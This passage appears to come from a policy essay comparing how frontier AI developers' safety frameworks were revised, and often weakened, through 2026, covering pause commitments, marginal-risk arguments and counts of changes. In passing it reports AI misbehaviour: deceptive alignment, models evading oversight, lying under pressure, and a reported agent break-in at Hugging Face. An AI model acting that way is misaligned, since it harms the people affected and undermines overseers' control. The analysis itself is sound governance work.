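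External review is a weaker check. Anthropic has to arrange it only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version also leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. It can therefore avoid a review by publishing more, which is at least a useful incentive. When the conditions apply, the rules are fairly strict:

- Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.
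- They see the report with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it.
- They publish their findings, and apart from keeping confidential information secret, they are free to criticize both the report and the company.

But Anthropic does not promise to wait for the reviews. It asks for comments within 30 days and says only that it will try to work towards having reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. In February 2026 none of its models required a review, though Anthropic was already running trials. Karnofsky has said that the threshold for requiring a review should ideally be lower, and that it was set at its current level partly because the team ran short of time.

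In April 2026 Anthropic loosened a rule about internal criticism. In version 3.0 it had promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. In version 3.1 it promises to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback" and no longer says that the reviewers must be separate from the people who write the report. The changelog mentions a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback, but not the removal of this requirement.

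### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the requirements at the higher levels would be very hard for one company to meet alone. Anthropic had considered defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

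Anthropic's example for its third reason does not quite support it. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the highest security level, is not currently possible, but the standard it now only recommends is SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky gives part of the missing argument. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He may well be right, but this is his judgment, and he does not estimate what SL4 alone would require.

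Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy distorted Anthropic's safety work. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, which he thought would do the public little good. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

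This is a serious problem, and Karnofsky's account of it is valuable because it reflects badly on his own company. It is a good argument against letting a developer judge whether it has reached a threshold that would force it to stop, but a weaker one for removing the threshold, since Anthropic could have asked outsiders to judge instead. Anthropic says no well-established organizations do this kind of review. Anthropic's judgments also remain under some of the same pressure, because calling a model highly capable can still oblige the company to delay it or submit to external review.

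He also thinks the policy misdirected staff. Preparing for ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but the goals for ASL-4 were so distant that teams could only try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He worries that the emphasis on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect duller work that would have improved its security overall.

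Karnofsky writes that some people thought ASL-3 security was supposed to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights, which he believes would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower bar. He does not say that this is why Anthropic changed its footnote about insiders in May 2025. But if the old wording did cover those employees, his account suggests that Anthropic could not have met it before releasing Claude Opus 4, which makes it more plausible that Anthropic made that revision for convenience.

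Karnofsky had pushed for a new policy for about a year. He opposed waiting until a threshold forced a change, because other developers might then conclude that they could scrap a safety rule as soon as it became inconvenient. He accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be the right choice, but doubts that anyone could define the circumstances well enough in advance to make it a rule. He expected that a company that paused as a warning would appear to be raising a false alarm in the political climate of 2026.

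Karnofsky is not a neutral source. He works for Anthropic and has disclosed that he is married to its president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promise. He thanked the company for announcing the change before it had to act on it, which he considered much better than dropping the rule on the eve of a release. But he argued that people had relied on the promise, and that even a company that is right to abandon a promise must accept the consequences of having made and broken it. Since Anthropic has shown that it can withdraw its commitments, he wants it to stop calling them commitments and say that it "intends" to do things. He has also said he will publicly admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself.

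Mowshowitz rejects the defense that the promise was always conditional. The exception in version 2 applied only if careless rivals had reached a threshold or were about to. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. He is right about biological and chemical weapons, because the new policy has no rule about who crosses that threshold first. With highly capable models, he is only partly right, because Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead.

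Other critics say that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, wrote that employees had told him so more than a dozen times. By his account, they said he should hold the company to it, and none said it would apply only if other developers adopted similar policies. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been clear and consistent.

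Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy, and that responsible scaling policies were the concrete proposal they lacked. After Anthropic rewrote its policy, Hubinger said that his claim had been narrower than critics remembered. He said the policy had made clear when Anthropic would pause, but he had not claimed that the conditions would never change. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

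Habryka's testimony is one critic's memory of private conversations, and Karnofsky said he was surprised at how few specific examples people had given of who promised what. But the testimony fits what Anthropic published, including a 2024 summary that called the policy a public commitment. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

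METR had already suggested an exception like this in 2023, when Karnofsky worked with it on the original proposal for such policies. Developers could continue if others were scaling dangerously, but they were supposed to say explicitly that their own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that this wording was too strong, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous.

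It is fair to say Anthropic broke a promise, even if it was right to do so. In 2023 it had told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, and few of them would have taken that to include removing the main consequence of missing a safeguard. Anthropic did follow its own procedure for amendments, so in that sense it broke no rule.

### What GovAI thought of the exchange

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They considered three options for a company that could not meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, or it could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise, explain why and offer something in return.

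They saw three main gains. Risk Reports cover models used inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer does in a structured way. The Roadmap replaces the undefined ASL-4 with concrete goals. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to try to match better ones.

They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would once have brought intense public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They doubted that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without copying the new reports. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval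 for releasing its most capable models.

They also describe a change in Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If Anthropic knew exactly what its rivals were doing, the two rules might often give the same result. In practice it often won't know, so the default will determine how strong its protections are.

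The loss of the pause commitment troubled Williams and Freund less than it did other critics, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Their preference for honesty depends on that view. Someone who thought there was a good chance Anthropic would have kept its word would see the loss as much greater.

### A clause that Anthropic had not needed

Anthropic appears never to have reached the point where its old policy required a pause. By February 2026, ASL-3 was the only stronger set of safeguards it had activated. It narrowed the security standard, then judged that the safeguards were ready when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

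Anthropic rewrote the requirement before it came due, so this revision doesn't quite fit the charge that developers rewrite requirements when they come due. But its leaders thought at the time that the requirement might come due within two years, and the person leading the rewrite saw no way to meet it without something close to a pause.

The defense that the first requirements were guesses doesn't fit well either. Karnofsky did learn from experience that rigid promises can distort a company's work, but Anthropic did not conclude that it had overestimated the danger or asked for too much protection. It still recommends security near SL4 for every frontier developer whose models reach these thresholds, including itself, though it no longer thinks it should have to meet that standard alone.

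Since the clause never applied, no one can know whether Anthropic would have honored it. Karnofsky does not believe that any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

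## Does competition justify a lower standard?

Anthropic gave up its pause commitment because it thought that stopping alone could make the world less safe. The argument has five steps:

1. Rivals will build equally dangerous systems whether or not the careful developer does.
2. If the careful developer stops, it falls behind and loses its influence over how other companies behave.
3. It also loses the ability to do safety research on the most capable models.
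4. Without that influence and research, rivals will become more dangerous.
5. If this extra danger is greater than the danger the developer removed by stopping, total risk has gone up.

The first four steps are factual claims, and a developer could be wrong about any of them. The fifth depends on the difference between absolute risk, the total danger a developer's models pose, and marginal risk, the danger they add to what rivals' models already pose. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". By calling those risks unavoidable, Anthropic assumes that the first step is true.

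### How well the premises hold up

The leading developers seem to be close together. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is his own estimate, and he isn't a neutral judge, because a close race makes Anthropic's reluctance to stop look more reasonable and the training delay he was announcing, of at least six weeks, look more generous.

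If he is right, a rival would soon build most of what Anthropic declined to build. But the size of the gap also determines how long a developer can wait without losing its lead. A company three months ahead could delay for six weeks and still be ahead. Against a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of the lead.

The gap doesn't show what rivals would do if the leader stopped. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz says more bluntly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself. If so, Anthropic helped to create some of the danger from rivals, and they might slow down if Anthropic did. Neither writer estimates how large this effect is.

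Amodei describes how Anthropic influences other companies through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for others. Mowshowitz uses this footnote to argue that a company doesn't have to be first to improve what others do.

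A recent case shows how one developer's commitment can influence another's, and the limits of that influence. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Two months later, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in, but without the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

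The claim about safety research has weakened as models have improved. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A developer that stopped training today could therefore study its existing models for a long time, although it might struggle to pay for the work if customers left for better ones. Continuing to compete doesn't guarantee that a company does enough of this research. Singh reported that Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, thought AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" and that he planned to work on independent evaluations.

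The argument also holds only if rivals are more dangerous than the developer that stops. RogerDearnaley illustrated this with rough odds in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Stopping alone is a bad bet if Anthropic's leaders think AI has about an 80% chance of going well when they build it quickly, but only 60% when someone else does. This reasoning is valid, but the leaders of any other company could reason the same way, and they can't all be right that their rivals are more dangerous.

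The evidence that rivals are worse is mixed. Amodei cited a July 2026 attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But he also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure.

### A worked example

Suppose, as a made-up example, that rivals pose a 4% risk of catastrophe and a careful developer adds 1%, for a total of about 5% (4.96% if the two risks are independent). Stopping would remove the developer's 1%, but it may also change what the rivals do.

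| Rivals' risk if the developer stops | Total if it stops | Total if it continues | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (rivals slow down too) | 3% | 5% | Stop, by 2 points |
| 4% (no effect on rivals) | 4% | 5% | Stop, by 1 point |
| 4.5% | 4.5% | 5% | Stop, by half a point |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | No difference |
| 6% | 6% | 5% | Continue, by 1 point |

Stopping is worse only if it raises the rivals' risk by more than one percentage point. That would be a large increase, more than a quarter of the risk they already pose. It could happen if the careful developer's safety methods were widely used and others couldn't replace them. It is less plausible if rivals copy little of what the careful developer does.

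The answer also depends on how honestly the developer estimates its own risk. If it believes it adds 1% but really adds 2%, stopping is worse than continuing only if the rivals' risk rises by more than two points as a result. No one can measure either quantity directly, and a developer that wants to continue will be tempted to underestimate its own risk and overestimate the increase in its rivals'. Williams and Freund saw the same temptation in Anthropic's old exception for cases where rivals were careless.

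A developer usually has options besides stopping permanently or continuing without a safeguard, such as pausing until the safeguard is ready. Suppose finishing it takes six weeks and would cut the developer's own risk from 1% to 0.4%, while the delay would raise its rivals' risk from 4% to 4.1%. The total risk would then be 4.5%, compared with 5% if the developer skipped the safeguard. Leaving the field permanently might raise the total to 6%. In that case, the developer should stay in the field but finish the safeguard before continuing.

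So an argument against stopping doesn't by itself justify a lower standard. A developer has to compare the risk that each safeguard removes with the risk that the delay adds. This comparison favors cheap, quick protections but may not favor security against state-backed thieves, which might require a pause of years if Karnofsky is right.

In the last row of the table, the developer is right to continue, but the total risk is still 5%. Competition can make continuing less dangerous than pausing without making the danger acceptable. A developer in that position has a strong reason to tell the public about the risk and to seek rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to win stronger regulation than its own reasoning required, though they recognized that the political climate made this difficult. Amodei has since published an outline for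 legislation.

### How every standard can sink

Suppose three developers score 90, 70 and 40 on a made-up scale of safeguard quality. The first two have promised only to stay at least 5 points above the lowest-scoring developer, so both could fall to 45 without breaking their promise. If a newcomer then releases an equally capable model with safeguards that score 20, the first two could fall to 25.

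Once developers have lowered their standards, none of them has to be the first to raise them again. The newcomer made no promises, and the others are still keeping theirs, which allow the lower standard. Critics therefore fear a ratchet, in which each careless release lets every other developer lower its standards and nothing makes them return to the higher ones.

Standards can fall even if no one is reckless. Suppose two developers' safeguards both score 80. Each developer promises to stay 5 points above the other, but each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points. Each believes its rival is at 70 and lowers its own safeguards to 75. In the next round, each believes its rival is at 65 and drops to 70. After four rounds both are at 60, and each still thinks it is more careful than the other.

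Developers do make decisions with poor information about each other. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Real companies also have reasons to keep their standards up, such as customers, staff, the law and their own beliefs about the danger. The examples only show that a promise to be safer than a rival does little to guarantee a minimum standard of safety.

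### Rules meant to stop the slide

OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements after a rival's release only if it meets four conditions, and these would prevent some of the slide in standards. The company must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, which should prevent a slide caused by mistaken beliefs. It must also acknowledge adjustments publicly, so outsiders could count them.

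The other two conditions are less useful against a ratchet. Small changes could each pass the test of not meaningfully increasing the overall risk, but ten that each added a tenth of a percentage point would together add a whole point. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival ties OpenAI's minimum to the rival's level of protection. None of the conditions requires OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

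Anthropic's rules cover its reasoning. Besides admitting to significant absolute risk in its Risk Reports, the company must do more if it determines that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It then has to explain:

- what it knows about how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk;
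- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The last item is valuable because a company that cites the race as its reason for continuing must report what it did to slow the race. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision.

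Anthropic has a good deal of discretion over when these rules apply, because it decides whether the industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role in a decision or only some role. The board and the Trust receive every Risk Report, so they could object if they thought management had understated how much the decision depended on rivals. But the rules don't limit how much absolute risk the two bodies may approve.

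A fixed minimum would do more to stop a ratchet. Anthropic has set one by promising to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it has set none for the stronger security that it only recommends. In the example with the newcomer, a developer with a fixed minimum of 60 could not lower its standard below 60.

### Slowing down together

A developer can also promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic's policy includes such promises for its most capable models. A promise like this puts a developer at little disadvantage while its rivals are careless, and it gives each rival a reason to be more careful, because others will then hold back too. But it works only if developers can check whether the others are holding back.

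Amodei's September plan was partly meant to solve this problem. He proposed that evaluators working inside each company verify its safety practices, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He argued that coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He also warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

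Altman said he agreed that developers needed "to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right". These statements are some evidence for Anthropic's view that the companies face a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but none wants to do it alone. They also weaken the assumption that rivals will press ahead whatever happens. However, a company with no intention of slowing down could have said the same things.

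In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they have better ways of understanding and monitoring AI behavior. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made a wider case for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's argument that progress should not put "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

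A shared limit would avoid the ratchet because it doesn't move when one developer becomes careless, but developers would all have to measure it the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 70 units. One divides the passage into 100 tokens and averages 0.7 per token, while the other divides it into 140 and averages 0.5. A rule that stops training when the average falls below 0.6 would stop only the second. Measuring error per character would remove this distortion, so the objection doesn't rule out a shared limit.

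The missing details about enforcement are more serious. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would also have to agree.

Until they do, each developer chooses how much to slow down alone. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that once AI was improving itself, it might need six more generations of Claude to reach extreme capabilities, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei presented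 the wait as "a first small step", and it may be useful as a precedent, but a delay this short would leave little time for safety work.

Each developer is also part of the competition that the others cite. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that five developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and that a terrorist needs only one of them. The risk is 4% if any model is available and zero if none is. Withdrawing one model leaves the risk at 4%, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have created the entire 4%. Marginal risk is therefore a poor guide to how much responsibility a company bears, although it is a reasonable guide to what the company can achieve alone.

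Amodei's case rests on more than marginal risk. He writes that he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This is a promise about absolute risk. Under the marginal argument, Anthropic should continue even with unsafe models if stopping would make its rivals worse. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out that it couldn't build AI safely, or why it would then stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it.

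## Have other developers' frameworks moved the same way?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each rewritten their frameworks and loosened an early rule. DeepMind no longer says it would put development on hold, Meta has removed the words "stop development" from its main rule, and xAI has dropped the numerical limits from its release criteria. But the three have also tightened more of their existing rules than Anthropic or OpenAI did in their major revisions.

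### How Google DeepMind decides that a risk is acceptable

DeepMind's current framework, version 3.1 of April 2026, no longer contains its original promise to put work on hold, or add protocols, if safeguards were not ready. Instead, Google DeepMind lists conditions for judging a model's risk acceptable for "further development or deployment". There are two for a model that people could misuse to cause severe harm:

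- Safeguards on the model's use must have brought the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. This applies only to releases outside Google.
- Security around the model's weights must reach a recommended level, or DeepMind must judge it adequate on other grounds.

The second condition also covers further development, so it could in principle stop a training run. But DeepMind may call its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If a model crossed DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks, where the recommended standard is Security Level 2+, and a rival protected a similar model only to Level 2, DeepMind could match the rival and continue. Unlike OpenAI's exception for careless rivals, DeepMind's rule does not require a public acknowledgement or stronger protection than the rival's.

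DeepMind also considers rivals' models when making decisions about releases, reasoning that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of developers' frameworks clause by clause, found that DeepMind first allowed this in version 3.0, in September 2025.

DeepMind argues that some safeguards protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This makes sense if several models are equally dangerous, because a thief can steal the one with the weakest security, but less so if DeepMind's model is the most capable, because stealing another model wouldn't give the thief the same capabilities.

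DeepMind may also move an alert that a model has triggered if it judges that the model is still far from the real threshold and that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic gave itself a similar power in 2023, but only during a pause. If a model passes a threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities, but it doesn't promise in that passage to stop work.

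### DeepMind's thresholds and security levels

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its makers did not intend. Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation, the ability to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier. A DeepMind representative said the company had built new tests for manipulation that included studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). This somewhat weakens the argument that persuasion is too hard to test before release.

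Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework added "tracked" levels for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. DeepMind must then assess the risk periodically, including from using the model inside Google. Autonomy is no longer a separate area in the framework.

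DeepMind also raised its recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to Level 2+. Level 2+ is the second of RAND's security levels plus protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders eleven months earlier.

DeepMind recommends higher levels for AI research: Level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. It adds that Level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Anthropic had reached a similar position two months earlier.

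DeepMind loosened its threshold for accelerating AI research in September 2025. Under version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Under version 3.0, the model must already have been used to do so, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Zhu points out that the new version drops the number, but dropping "can" may matter more, because DeepMind no longer has to act on the ability until someone has used it. The new baseline is also ambiguous, since "historical rates" could include recent years in which AI had already sped up research.

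Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions. Zhu counted 17 existing commitments that DeepMind weakened or removed in this revision, and judged that DeepMind did not clearly disclose any of them in the announcement. For version 3.1, DeepMind clearly announced eight of the ten commitments it strengthened and none of the six it weakened.

The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the latest version an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security. It criticizes the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. The governance section is a single paragraph that names no person or committee. Version 2.0 named three councils, which DeepMind replaced with an "appropriate governance function" in version 3.0.

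### Meta's stop at Critical

Meta began with a stopping rule. In version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta (2025) said it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. For the High level, one below critical, the rule was "Do not release".

But the Critical threshold was hard to reach. A model had to "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios, such as breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. If a rival's model could do the same, Meta could argue that its own was not unique. Meta's first framework also required security at Critical only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

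By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file without changing the version number or publishing an explanation. Zhu found two substantial changes:

- The original covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The replacement covered only those that exceed existing capabilities.
- The rule against release now referred to a threat scenario instead of a catastrophic outcome. This was probably stricter, because a threat scenario is only one part of the path to a catastrophe.

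In April 2026 Meta published version 2 of its framework under a new name, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main rule used to say "we will stop development", but now says only that Meta "will implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The introduction says Meta would deploy or develop a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Safeguards are therefore still a condition for development, but Meta states less plainly what happens if they are missing.

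For models at the High risk level, Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and disclosed this in its changelog. The practical change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old rule also required Meta to use safeguards to reduce a High model's risk to moderate, at which point Meta could release it. The new rule adds that Meta needs "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu acknowledges that the change went in both directions but counts it as a weakening, as the study's rules require for every such change.

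Version 2 is stricter in other ways. To reach the threshold, a model now only has to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, not uniquely enable it, so Meta can't avoid the threshold just because a rival's model has the same ability. Meta also added loss of control to the dangers it assesses, and promised to publish a safety report with each frontier model it releases.

Meta announced the new framework together with its safety report on Muse Spark, a model it had tested under the new rules. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "more rigorous", which is mostly fair. But Meta was finishing the rules while preparing a model they would govern, so, like Anthropic and OpenAI, it had the opportunity to fit the rules to the model.

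In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The delay is evidence that Meta will sometimes hold a model back. Meta would have to identify the threshold the model reached or the missing safeguard to show that its framework caused the delay.

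### xAI's missing numbers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 and revised it in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu found no published account of what had changed in any of these revisions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the February and August versions of xAI's framework. In February, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. Reading a report is a much weaker check than attacking the system it describes. The August version also describes xAI's numerical thresholds as ones it "may utilize" (xAI, 2025).

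In the December framework, xAI (2025) kept that wording, but it also stated two limits as its criteria for deploying a model:

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry.
- It had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

The second limit was lenient, because a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. But outsiders could run MASK themselves to check whether a model met the limit. xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

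Instead, xAI removed the numerical limits six months later. In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) says it "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This covers more than the old limits, which applied only to deployment, but the section on accepting risk gives no figure that a model must meet. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk.

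xAI did expand its protections against cyberattacks. In December it relied on training its models to refuse, because outside tests had put them below human professionals. In June it acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and listed filters and monitoring of live systems among its safeguards. Here xAI did what a safety framework is supposed to make a developer do, adding protection as the danger grew.

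### What outside comparisons can measure

Most outside comparisons assess a framework at one point in time, so they can show which company has the better policy more easily than whether a policy has weakened.

METR's survey of common elements now covers twelve policies. It shows which ideas have spread, but an element can remain in a policy after the developer has weakened it.

*Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies, compares major developers' frameworks with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It lists the version assessed for each company, which would help anyone repeating the comparison later. The version number may not be enough to identify the text assessed for Meta, because Meta changed its framework without changing the number.

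Stelling and colleagues, whose ratings come from the organization SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. xAI and DeepMind revised their frameworks during the work, so the researchers could compare versions. They found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific without clear justification. For example, xAI scored lower on third-party checks because its framework no longer promised outside testing. They also noted that Anthropic had at least explained why it removed its pause commitment.

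Zhu's study is the only one of these designed to measure change. Zhu collected 43 versions and re-uploaded copies of twelve developers' frameworks, then traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, consequences, strength or disclosure, or the people responsible for it. The table shows the results for the five developers, leaving out a ten-day revision of xAI's first draft. "Weakened" includes commitments that a developer removed or moved to another document.

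| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
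| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the substantial changes to existing commitments weakened them. Without Anthropic, the figure is still 67%. In the table, 59% of the changes to existing commitments at DeepMind, Meta and xAI combined weakened them, compared with 88% at Anthropic and 94% at OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the two Anthropic revisions counted were major rewrites and Zhu did not trace most of its smaller ones.

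The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became less safe overall, because Zhu's count gives every change the same weight. Dropping a promise to stop development counts as much as reviewing a policy every twelve months instead of every six. A new commitment to publish a report may do little to replace a lost safeguard.

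Zhu also found that when companies published an account of a revision, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the substantial changes and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. They failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that they were hiding anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe what they have added.

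Claude models did much of the coding, and no human checked it independently of Zhu. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they agreed closely with Zhu about the direction of changes, but less about whether companies had announced them. The direction figures are therefore more reliable than the disclosure figures. Claude's developer is one of the companies under study, so independent human coders would be a better check than more Claude models.

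The last table compares the developers' rules for stopping. The OpenAI entry is based on the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published a separate framework for regulators in 2026, but it says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

| Developer | Earlier clause | Current clause | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
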